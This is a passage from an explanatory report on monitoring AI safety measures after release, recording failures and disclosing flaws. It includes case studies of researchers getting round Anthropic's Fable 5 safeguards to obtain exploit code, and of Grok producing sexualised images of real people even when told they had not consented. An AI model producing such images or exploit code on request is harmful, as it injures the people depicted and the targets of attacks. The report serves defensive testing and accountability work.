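| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| New model or further training | Refusals may change in any kind of conversation | Most of the tests from before release |
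| Filter tightened or loosened | The failure rate and false alarm rate usually move in opposite directions | Forbidden and harmless requests, on the whole product |
| System instructions rewritten | The model may take on a new role or drop an old rule | Regression test and long conversations |
| New feature, such as editing photographs | Users can cause harms that earlier tests didn't cover | New tests for the feature, before launch |
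| New users or a new country | The mix of requests changes | Cases from the new group, with new weights |
| New attack published | Many people can now use it | The attack and variations on it |

Some of these triggers have a basis in law. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess any new function that would critically affect their risks before deploying it. They must also send the assessment to the European Commission, as Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* explains. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, is investigating whether the social network X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). It is hard to write a good risk assessment for a new image editor without trying the editor, though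 the assessment isn't a test.

A change can trigger a new test only if somebody notices it. A supplier may alter its model without telling the company that built an application on it, or an attack may circulate for weeks in a private chat group. Tests on a fixed schedule limit how long such a change can go unnoticed. If tests are 90 days apart, a fault that appears at a random time and that the test can detect will last an average of 45 days before the next test, and at most 90.

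Running the full set of tests every night would be expensive, but a smaller set can detect a sharp rise in failures. Suppose a provider sends 200 forbidden requests each night and normally sees two failures. If a faulty update stops the filter from loading and the failure rate jumps to 35%, the next run will show about 70 failures. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% still requires the full set.

### A working programme

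A provider of an image generator might begin with a regression test of 2,000 requests, some forbidden and some harmless. The provider would run the test after every change and add each newly confirmed failure to it, along with variations on that failure.

The regression test needs a second set of cases that the developers haven't seen, as in Google's assurance evaluations. Each month, a separate group could write 500 new requests by the same rules. If the product fails on 0.2% of the regression set and 3% of the new cases, the corrections probably don't work much beyond the old examples. Once the developers have seen the new cases, the group can move them to the regression set and write others.

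The provider reviews a random sample of real traffic. The sample should include requests that the filters passed as harmless, because a review of blocked requests can find false alarms but not harmful requests that the filters missed. A second sample can include a larger share of rare, risky conversations, with the results weighted to correct for their overrepresentation.

User reports can reveal failures that don't appear in tests or samples, but the number of reports is a poor measure of the failure rate. A newspaper article can double the reports in a day even if the product hasn't changed. Failures can also go unreported. A person in crisis may close the window of a counselling chatbot without reporting anything, and someone who asked for a nude picture of a classmate is unlikely to report getting it. The classmate may not have an account, so the reporting form has to be open to people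 who don't use the product.

The last part of testing during deployment is a bounty, a payment to outsiders who report a way around a safety measure. The AI Security Institute lists bounty platforms among the third parties that can gather evidence for a developer. Keeping a bounty open after release lets people try attacks that didn't exist at launch. But a bounty doesn't measure how often a safety measure fails, and a month without reports may only mean that the payment is too small to interest skilled attackers.

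### Setting a weekly alarm

Suppose a chatbot's provider reviews 5,000 relevant conversations a week, in which users show signs of being in crisis, and the chatbot normally mishandles 0.1% of them. The provider should expect 5 failures a week, but the number will vary by chance. If failures are independent, the chance of seeing exactly k of them is approximately

e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!,

where λ is the expected number. This is the Poisson distribution, and the provider can use it to choose how many failures should set off an alarm.

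| Alarm threshold | False alarm at the normal rate of 0.1% | Alarm if the rate rises to 0.2% | Alarm if it rises to 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 13% of weeks | 78% | 98% |
| 10 or more | 3% | 54% | 93% |
| 12 or more | 0.5% | 30% | 82% |

A threshold of 10 is a reasonable compromise. It gives between one and two false alarms a year and catches a tripling of the failure rate in about 93% of weeks, but it misses a doubling in nearly half of weeks.

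To catch a doubling with fewer false alarms, the provider can also add up the failures over four weeks and raise an alarm at 30. This four-week total and four weekly checks with a threshold of 10 each catch about 96% of doublings that last the full four weeks. But the total has only a 2% chance of a false alarm over those four weeks, compared with 12% for the weekly checks. The total reacts slowly to a sudden fault, so it is sensible to use both.

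The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If they always came in pairs, perhaps because users repeated any question that got a bad answer, the false alarm rate at a threshold of 10 would rise from 3% to 11%. Counting affected users instead of conversations would avoid this problem. A new grader or a new definition of "relevant" can also set off the alarm even if the chatbot hasn't changed, so the provider should apply the old and new methods to the same conversations before switching.

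Increases in failures are harder for a small company to detect. With 500 conversations a week, it would expect an average of only 0.5 failures. An alarm set at three or more failures a week would rarely be false, but it would catch a tripling of the failure rate in only 19% of weeks. The company would do better to rely on repeated tests and investigate every failure it finds.

Reviewing conversations also takes a lot of work. At one minute each, 5,000 conversations take about 83 hours, or a full working week for two people. Long conversations would take much more time.

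After an alert, the provider first checks whether the sample or the grading has changed, then runs its regression test on the current and previous versions. If the current version does clearly worse, the provider can restore the previous one while it looks for the cause. Providers should not wait for ten failures when one is serious enough. For example, if the model gives a suicidal user instructions for suicide, the provider should act the same day.

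### The June 2026 withdrawal of two models

An outside report of a weakness can lead to much more than a repair. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government applied export controls that required the company to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

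According to Anthropic, the order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safety measures. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. The public explanation of its reasons therefore comes largely from Anthropic, the company it restricted.

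Anthropic considered the weakness minor. It found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. According to Fortune (2026), a cybersecurity chief executive who saw the research said it wasn't geared toward offensive purposes.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak that only gets answers to requests within this margin has defeated the filter without obtaining anything especially harmful. Testers should count these jailbreaks separately, because combining them with attacks that obtain dangerous material would overstate the harm.

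Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body for AI, tested the old and new measures. Anthropic reports that the center's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's statement doesn't include the number of cases behind the 99% or how much false alarms increased. The 99% also applies only to the technique Amazon reported, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block other techniques.

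The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In a letter described by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider the decision if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also opened a programme on the bounty platform HackerOne for reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and announced a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

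### Grok's images of real people

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built Grok into Musk's social network X. According to Virginia's lawsuit, as described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), Grok offered image generation and editing to all users in December 2025. Users could give it a photograph of a real person and ask it to change the person's clothing or pose.

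The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images in the study contained people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people presented as women. The figures don't separate people who had consented from people who hadn't, so they aren't a failure rate, but they show that anyone who sampled the public output could see the problem. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images that Grok generated and users spread on X.

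The company restricted Grok's image tools in stages. On 9 January 2026, Grok began telling users on X that they needed a paid subscription to make or edit images. The standalone Grok app still let people make images without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January, xAI announced limits on image editing for all Grok users. Ofcom welcomed the change the next day but continued the investigation it had opened on 12 January, as Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) reports.

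Outsiders quickly tested the restrictions. In WIRED's *Elon Musk’s Grok ‘Undressing’ Problem Isn’t Fixed*, Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics reported that the group could still generate photorealistic nudity on Grok's website, including in ways that no longer worked on X. WIRED's reporters used free accounts on the website in Britain and the United States to remove clothing from pictures of two men. In the British version of the app, a similar request led to a question about the user's year of birth. Desmarais (2026) of Euronews reported that a think tank's mid-January analysis also found that people were still using Grok to make explicit images.

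Nine Reuters reporters carried out the most detailed retest, which the news agency published on 3 February as Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The six men and three women, in the United States and Britain, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They then asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, and told the chatbot in invented stories that the people shown had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results:

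| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 failures, the reporters had warned Grok that the person pictured was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that a colleague had been abused as a child and definitely didn't consent, and Grok produced two pictures of him in a bikini.

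The fall from 82% to 67% doesn't show that Grok improved. Even if the prompts are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 32. The uncertainty is actually greater, because the same nine people wrote the prompts and some were follow-ups to earlier ones. X and xAI didn't answer questions about whether they had changed anything between the two rounds.

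Grok's failures may also have been more common than the table shows. It produced no sexualised image in 24 cases, but only 7 of those included a message calling the request inappropriate. In others, Grok didn't respond, gave a generic error or drew somebody else. A technical fault can prevent an image even when no safety measure has worked, and the next attempt might succeed.

Two weeks after the announcement, Grok still produced sexualised images of real people in response to simple requests that openly stated the lack of consent. Reuters sent identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every time, so refusing such requests was technically possible. The percentages don't describe ordinary use. The reporters also didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their results can't show how often Grok would have produced those.

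### The investigations and lawsuits

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its service. According to heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*, the Commission saw no need for immediate measures because X had repeatedly tried to control the problem and adjust its filters. Reuters began its second round of prompts the day after the announcement.

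Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. On the same day, Ofcom (2026) explained that it couldn't investigate illegal images made with the standalone Grok service. Britain's Online Safety Act covers content that users share with one another or find through a search, but generally not a picture that a chatbot makes for one person. Ofcom could still pursue X, but outside testers had found weaker protection on Grok's separate website.

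Ofcom also did some testing of its own. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom announced an audit of X and Grok on X for February and March, using accounts and devices under its control. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives no audit results, but reports a different fault in the evidence Ofcom gathered. Under certain conditions, accounts without a completed age check could still see pornography on X. X corrected this after Ofcom raised it. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content and promised another update before the end of the year.

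On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws. Virginia's attorney general alleges that the companies removed standard safety measures to attract users, and that weak protection was "not a failure but a feature". Rankin reports that SpaceX's AI subsidiary said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. The company also said it acts against the accounts of people who try to break those protections and notifies the police.

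At the start of December 2026, the European Commission's and Ofcom's investigations and the American lawsuits were still unresolved. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under the Digital Services Act assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the product had tens of millions of monthly users. Reviewing 5,000 conversations a week would have left a team of that size little time for anything else.

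### Retesting an announced fix

X's announcement was partly accurate. The changes it described blocked sexualised images in public posts on X, with further restrictions in unnamed places where such images were illegal. A reader could easily have taken the announcement to mean that Grok no longer made these images anywhere. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced them in the same large numbers, but the chatbot still made them on request.

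A fix can work on one route to a model and not on another. The social network may filter what Grok posts, while the website uses different system instructions and the app adds an age check. A customer who uses the API may not get the consumer product's filters at all. Correcting the model's refusals helps wherever the updated model runs, but a new filter helps only where the provider adds it.

A retest has to cover each route to the model separately, with free and paid accounts and in several countries. For Grok, the routes might be public posts on X, the chatbot within X, the app, the website and the API. With two kinds of account and three countries, that makes 30 combinations, or 300 requests at ten per combination. If half the requests in a combination still produce a forbidden image, the chance of seeing none in ten requests is only 0.1%. At a failure rate of 5%, the chance is 60%, so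 any combination that passes needs a larger test before the provider can call the problem solved.

The provider should run these tests first, since it knows what it changed and can see which measure acted. But it has an interest in defining the problem narrowly, and it may not think to test a route that another team manages. An outsider with an ordinary account sees what a customer sees. Ideally, outsiders would know exactly what the provider claims to have fixed and when it made the change, and would choose their own requests without warning the provider. They should test again a few weeks later, because a later update can undo a fix.

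Some retests have become legally riskier because, since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. The Reuters reporters used photographs of themselves and of colleagues who were taking part.

An outside retest can also be wrong or unfair. Ninety-eight prompts are too few to measure how often a rare failure happens, and testers who publish only their most shocking examples may make a rare failure look common. Reuters reported the number of prompts as well as the failures, so readers can check the percentages. If X had responded with its own counts for each route, before and after the change, readers could have compared them with Reuters's results.

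### Testing a model whose weights are public

Once a model's weights are public, regression tests of the original file will keep giving much the same result, so the provider's time is better spent testing new attacks. The provider can also download popular altered versions, test whether they still refuse harmful requests, and ask companies that run the model for reports.

The provider can correct some of the problems it finds. It can publish a new version of the model or its filters, fix its own hosted service at once, and ask hosting sites to remove an altered version that people are using to cause harm. An update helps only the companies that install it. If it cuts the failure rate from 2% to 0.5%, and companies handling 60% of the traffic install it, the overall rate falls only to 1.1%.

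Publishing a corrected version of the weights would still prevent many accidental failures, because most companies don't want their chatbot to mishandle a customer in distress. It does much less to prevent deliberate misuse, since attackers can keep the old version or choose an altered copy that suits them better. A company that runs downloaded weights therefore has to do much of the work that the provider of a hosted service would do. It needs its own regression test, its own sample of conversations where the law allows, and somebody who watches for the provider's updates. When a failure is found after release, the most useful result for the provider may be a new test that the next model has to pass before its weights are published.

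## Recording shortcomings and corrective actions

When a safety measure fails, the provider has to decide what kind of problem it is, who should deal with it and how to check the repair. A written record lets other people follow those decisions after the staff who made them have left and a new model has replaced the old one.

### Five kinds of problem

A shortcoming is a confirmed gap between what a safety measure does and what a rule requires or the provider claims. A known limitation is a gap that the provider has described and does not claim to cover. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, and an incident is an event in which harm occurred or nearly occurred. In quality management, a nonconformity is any failure to meet a requirement, including a procedural one.

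| | Image generator | Watermark | Chatbot and a user in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known limitation | The filter can't tell whether the person pictured has consented | Very short texts carry no mark | The provider has tested only English and Spanish |
| Shortcoming | 3% of forbidden requests succeed, but the provider claims less than 0.1% | The detector misses 30% of cropped pictures, but the provider claims 5% | The chatbot stops suggesting human help after 50 messages |
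| Vulnerability | A certain wording gets past the filter | Someone can copy the mark onto a genuine photograph | Calling the conversation a novel turns off the crisis response |
| Incident | A pupil makes a nude picture of a classmate | A newspaper dismisses a genuine photograph as synthetic | A suicidal user receives information about methods |
| Nonconformity | The provider skips a monthly test that its own rules require | The provider releases the product before testing the detector | Nobody reviews the week's sample of conversations |

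The same problem can belong to several rows. A prompt that gets past the generator's filter is a vulnerability before anyone uses it. It becomes evidence of a shortcoming when the provider confirms it, and it leads to an incident when a pupil tries it on a classmate's photograph. A skipped test is a nonconformity even if the generator works correctly.

A provider can honestly reclassify a shortcoming as a known limitation in its documentation if it also withdraws the claim that the product failed to meet. Doing so does not remedy a failure to meet a legal requirement. The EU ban on generators of intimate images, for example, calls for reasonable and adequate safety measures, and a warning that the filter sometimes fails is not such a measure.

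Definitions of flaws and incidents vary. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a "flaw" as any conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It also counts a policy violation as an incident, even if it caused no harm. Two databases that use different definitions can therefore report very different numbers of incidents for the same product.

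### When a report is substantiated

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content must monitor any "substantiated compliance shortcomings" in their marking and detection, whether they find these themselves or relevant third parties report them. They must then take appropriate corrective action. The code's glossary defines neither "substantiated" nor "corrective action", so each provider needs its own rule for what counts as each. If its rule for "substantiated" is too strict, the provider can ignore most outside reports.

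A shortcoming can reasonably be considered substantiated when someone other than the reporter has reproduced it on a known version with known settings and measured how often it happens.

Failures are hard to reproduce because generative models give different answers to the same request. Suppose a user reports a request that produced a forbidden picture, and an engineer repeats it ten times without getting one. If the request produces a forbidden picture 3% of the time, there is a 74% chance that ten attempts will produce none, so the engineer has learned very little. The engineer would need 99 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

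The engineer may also be testing the wrong version. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it, and the user's location. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' products. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Providers can also be vague about settings. Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic had published results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term, which makes those results hard for outsiders to repeat.

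The failure rate helps the provider set priorities, but a severe failure needs attention even before its rate is known. The provider can measure the rate while repairing the failure.

Reports about child abuse images need separate handling because the reporter could commit an offence by keeping or sending the evidence. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, explain that reporting hotlines in the United States are allowed to hold such images but not to generate them. A hotline can therefore confirm what an image shows, but it can't rerun the request to measure how often the product fails.

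Providers have an interest in rejecting complaints about their products. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed an independent panel to settle disputes over these complaints and an automated process for verifying reports. Such a panel could have ruled on the hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5.

### Correction and corrective action

ISO 9000, the international standard for quality management vocabulary, distinguishes between a correction, which fixes a problem that has been found, and a corrective action, which removes the cause so that the problem doesn't come back.

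Suppose a chatbot stops suggesting human help late in long conversations. Sending the affected users details of a helpline is a correction. If engineers find that the safety instructions drop out of the model's input after 50 messages, changing the software to keep them there is a corrective action. When OpenAI responded to the sycophantic GPT-4o update, restoring the old model was a correction, and adding sycophancy tests to the release process was a corrective action.

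ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, builds on the same distinction. An organisation that finds a nonconformity must control it and deal with the consequences. It must then look for the cause, check whether similar problems exist elsewhere, take any action needed, review whether the action worked, and keep evidence of all this. The standard doesn't set an acceptable failure rate, so an organisation can follow the procedure and still have a weak filter.

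The cause of a failure is often easier to find in the software around a model than in the model itself. Further training may reduce a model's failures without anyone learning why they happened. The record should then give the cause as unknown. The provider also needs to retest more broadly, because it can't use the cause to predict which other requests might fail.

A provider may understand why its watermark failed but be unable to correct the pictures that people have already downloaded. It may still be able to improve the detector so that it finds damaged marks. If the provider replaces the detector, the code requires the new one to work at least as well as the old one and to recognise content that the provider marked earlier.

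### A worked entry

A good record lets someone who wasn't involved understand the failure, repeat the test and judge the fix. In the invented entry below, the provider of an image generator has claimed that fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for a forbidden image succeed.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement breached | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for a realistic sexual image of an identifiable person without consent may produce one |
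| Discovery | On 3 March a woman complained about an edited photograph of herself; the safety team reproduced the failure on 4 March |
| Affected versions | Version 3.2, released on 24 February |
| Conditions | Photo editing in the app and on the website, when a user asks for four pictures at once |
| Measured rate | 12 failures in 400 requests: 3%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 5.2% |
| Severity | High: the images can seriously harm the people pictured, and users need no special skill |
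| Interim step | From 4 March, users can edit only one picture at a time |
| Cause | The output filter checked only the first of the four pictures |
| Correction | The provider deleted the forbidden images it could find on its servers |
| Corrective action | Version 3.3 checks every picture, and a new release test compares the number of pictures checked with the number delivered |
| Retest of version 3.3 | No failures in 400 new requests: upper bound 0.75% |
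| Reworded requests | 3 failures in 300: 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 2.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 20 in 1,000 before the change, 45 in 1,000 after it |
| Remaining risk | The provider has not yet shown that version 3.3 meets the requirement; reworded requests still get through |
| Owner | Head of image safety |
| Dates | Complaint 3 March, new version 10 March, retest 13 March, next review 27 March |
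| People informed | The woman who complained, business customers who use the editing feature, and the authority where the law requires it |

The corrective action clearly had an effect. If version 3.3 still failed 3% of the time, the chance of no failures in 400 requests would be about 1 in 200,000. The testers wrote new requests by the same rules because the developers had already seen the original 400.

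However, the retest doesn't show that the product meets its requirement. The upper bound of 0.75% is seven and a half times the permitted 0.1%, and the provider would need about 3,000 clean results to lower it to 0.1%. The true bound may also be higher. If the testers used photographs of 80 volunteers, with five requests for each, and the correlation between results for the same volunteer was 0.5, the 400 requests would count as only about 133 independent ones. The bound would then be about 2.25%.

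The reworded requests revealed a second shortcoming. Even the lower end of the interval, 0.2%, is above the permitted rate. The filter now checks every picture, so these failures must have a different cause, and the provider should open a new entry for them. If the provider had only blocked the wording in the woman's complaint, it could have rerun her request, seen a refusal and closed the case while similar requests still succeeded.

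The repair has also made the product refuse 25 more harmless requests per 1,000, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 40. This isn't surprising, because a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pictures will block at least one picture in about 4% of requests for four pictures. The provider could reduce these refusals by withholding only the blocked picture and delivering the rest.

A record should include unsuccessful repairs and retests too. If a safety measure still fails on 0.5% of requests after a repair, it has a 13% chance of getting through a 400-request test without a failure. If the provider runs the test five times and records only the best result, the chance of recording no failures rises to about 51%. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, has developers explain how they deal with unreported results and whether they tested a different version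 from the one they released.

### Where records appear

The full entry belongs in the provider's internal register, where engineers can link it to the code, logs and earlier failures. Other people usually see only part of it.

A model card describes a model, and a system card describes the whole product. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that companies need more than model cards to judge their risks. In the invented entry, for example, the fault was in the software that called the filter, so a card about the model alone might omit it. A card written for a product's release also can't include a failure discovered a month later unless the provider updates the card.

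Some providers publish post-mortems of individual failures, such as OpenAI's on sycophancy and Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions on real websites. These can include detailed accounts of causes and corrections. But the provider chooses which failures to write about, so the number of post-mortems is a poor measure of how often its products fail.

Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's incidents monitor, collect reports about many companies' products. They can help readers notice that several products have failed in the same way, but like user reports, they can't supply a failure rate.

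Authorities can see material that the public can't. On a reasoned request from a market surveillance authority, signatories of the EU code must provide a high-level description of how they comply and access to their marking and detection tools. EU law protects the trade secrets and confidential information that the authority obtains. The code's wording on these requests doesn't specifically mention a register of shortcomings.

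### How much providers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on their disclosure of 100 kinds of information about their main models. Twelve published tests of what their models could do, but only four published tests of their models' risks at release. Three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published test results showing how well their safety measures worked, but none supplied the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat those tests.

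Seven of the 100 items concern monitoring after release, including bug bounties, channels for reporting flaws, and disclosure of security and misuse incidents. On average, the companies met 43% of these seven items. IBM met all of them, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. All 13 companies published a change log, but a log can list a new version without describing the failure that prompted it or the result of a retest.

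The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. This is weak evidence that companies became more secretive, because 55 of the 100 items were new and only nine were unchanged. The number of companies that prepared their own reports fell from 14 to seven. Wan and colleagues also found individual cases where a company stopped publishing something it had published before, which is stronger evidence.

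Products built on these models have even less documentation. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents at the end of 2025 and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries, eight for each agent. It found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card. Claude Code was the best documented, with information for all eight entries, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information for one each.

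Kale and colleagues looked for public cards for 14 popular image and video generators. Five, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had none. Three cards reported tests on explicit sexual content, and only the two for OpenAI's Sora models reported tests on child sexual abuse material.

These audits cover only what their researchers could find, so they may miss some published information. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for information on six companies, and for an average of 13 items per company, it found relevant material that the human team had missed. The results also depend on what an auditor accepts as a report. Kale and colleagues give Google's Imagen 4 no credit for testing related to children or explicit content, although Google mentions both in its model card, possibly because they wanted more detail. They also warn that a product without documentation may still have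 safety measures.

Published results can be both scarce and hard to check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) argues that safety claims are least reproducible where they matter most. None of these audits counted how many shortcomings companies had confirmed and corrected, so a short public list may mean that a company has few failures, monitors poorly, or records many failures privately.

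### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Software companies have spent about 30 years working out how outsiders should report security problems. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher tells the vendor first and publishes only after the vendor has had time to fix the problem. Cattell and colleagues proposed extending this practice to AI flaws that aren't security vulnerabilities. For example, a chatbot can respond badly to a person in crisis without any attacker being involved.

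In 2025 Longpre and another group of researchers developed the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop. The paper makes three proposals: a standard form for reporting flaws and rules of conduct for researchers; disclosure programmes run by AI providers, with legal protection for good-faith testers; and a shared system for sending reports to everyone they concern. The legal protection matters because testing a safety measure often breaks the provider's terms of use.

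Sharing reports is especially useful for AI because the same attack often works on several companies' models, and many products use the same model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a system of tags that organisations could subscribe to. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency to reports about effects on cybersecurity.

Longpre and colleagues then compared 12 existing reporting systems. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Three systems allowed anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. They found little evidence that AI developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw. A researcher who wanted to warn several companies therefore had to fill in a different form for each.

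FLARE-AI is an open-source tool for reporting flaws in AI systems, designed with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool doesn't accept the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the reporter must fill in only six of up to 30 fields, and can download the finished report or send it to several organisations at once.

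Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the version of their flaw-reporting system launched in July 2026 was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. One planned route sends reports to the CERT Coordination Center, which has long handled reports of software vulnerabilities. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that the Center's experts will review the reports and, where necessary, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give a flaw an identifier in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

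FLARE-AI may reduce paperwork, but its designers haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. It also can't make a provider act on a report. The rule of waiting for a fix before publishing may also be difficult to apply, because further training might cut a model's failure rate from 3% to 0.5% without bringing it to zero. The reporter and the provider need to agree at the start on what failure rate will count as fixed, and on a date for publication if the provider doesn't reach that rate.

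### Should failures be public?

Publication lets outsiders check a provider's account and lets other companies look for the same fault. It also tells customers which versions to avoid. In the invented example, a company that had built a photo-editing service on version 3.2 could stop offering four pictures at once. Publication makes selective reporting harder, too. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term "safetywashing" for disclosures that make a product look safe without improving its safety, and recommends third-party audits as one remedy.

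The main objection is that details can help attackers. The exact wording that gets past a filter is useful to anyone who wants a forbidden image. Even a general statement can do harm because, as Kale and colleagues point out, information about safety measures helps offenders identify poorly protected models. A central collection of flaw reports would be a tempting target for thieves, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports it produces.

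Publication can also expose users if a record quotes their conversations, and it can discourage candour. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies report few risks partly because disclosure could increase their liability and make lawsuits more likely. An engineer who expects every entry to be published may write "unexpected output" instead of "the filter didn't run".

The security objection is strongest for working attack instructions and much weaker for most other fields in a record. An attacker gains little from knowing the date of a repair or the number of requests in a retest. Companies sometimes make this kind of distinction in practice. Eight of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored disclosed how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

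A provider can therefore give different readers different amounts of detail. The authority gets the full record in confidence, including the requests that got past the safety measures. Affected customers and other providers get enough detail to protect their own products. The public gets a summary specific enough to check, with the affected versions, the dates, the failure rates before and after the repair, the number of tests and the remaining risk.

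A provider can withhold the details of an attack until the attack no longer works, which may be well before the permanent repair. In the invented example, the provider could have described the four-picture fault on 4 March, when it switched the feature off. It should withhold the reworded requests for longer, because version 3.3 still fails on some of them. In the meantime, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. Readers could use it to check the record once it was released.

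An authority may not have enough staff to read what it receives, and a provider can delay publication for years by describing a fault as "not yet fixed". Agreeing on a publication date in advance limits the delay, with an extension only if the provider can show that publishing would put people at risk. For a model with public weights, a complete fix may never be possible because some people will keep the faulty version. The provider can privately warn the companies that host the model, give them a few weeks to add a filter, and then publish what everyone else who runs it needs to know.

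## How tests and records are used to show conformity

Conformity means meeting the requirements of a law, code or standard and having evidence that others can check. A provider's test results and records of failures can serve as that evidence. How much they prove depends on what the rule requires, which is often vague, and on whether anyone with the power to act examines them.

### From a requirement to an inspection

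Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The provider of an image generator might turn "robust" into a claim that its detector finds the mark in at least 98% of compressed pictures. The provider tests the claim and records the version, the strength of the compression, the number of pictures and the number of misses. A market surveillance authority, the public body that checks whether products on sale obey the law, can then ask for evidence and run its own test.

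If the authority compresses 1,000 marked pictures and the detector finds the mark in 940 of them, the 95% confidence interval is about 92.5% to 95.5%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between this result and the provider's 98%. The provider may have compressed its pictures less or tested an older version. If its records include those details, the authority can repeat the original test and find the reason for the gap. Without them, neither side can show who is right, and the 98% loses most of its value as evidence.

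Careful records don't show conformity if the provider tested too little. The EU's transparency code covers both compression and cropping, for example, and even a complete, accurate record of a compression test is no evidence that the mark survives cropping.

### How much weight each document has

| Document | Does a provider have to follow it? | What following it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Law, such as the AI Act | Yes | The provider has met its legal duty |
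| Harmonised standard | No | Authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers |
| Code of practice | No, signing is voluntary | It helps the provider show compliance but creates no presumption |
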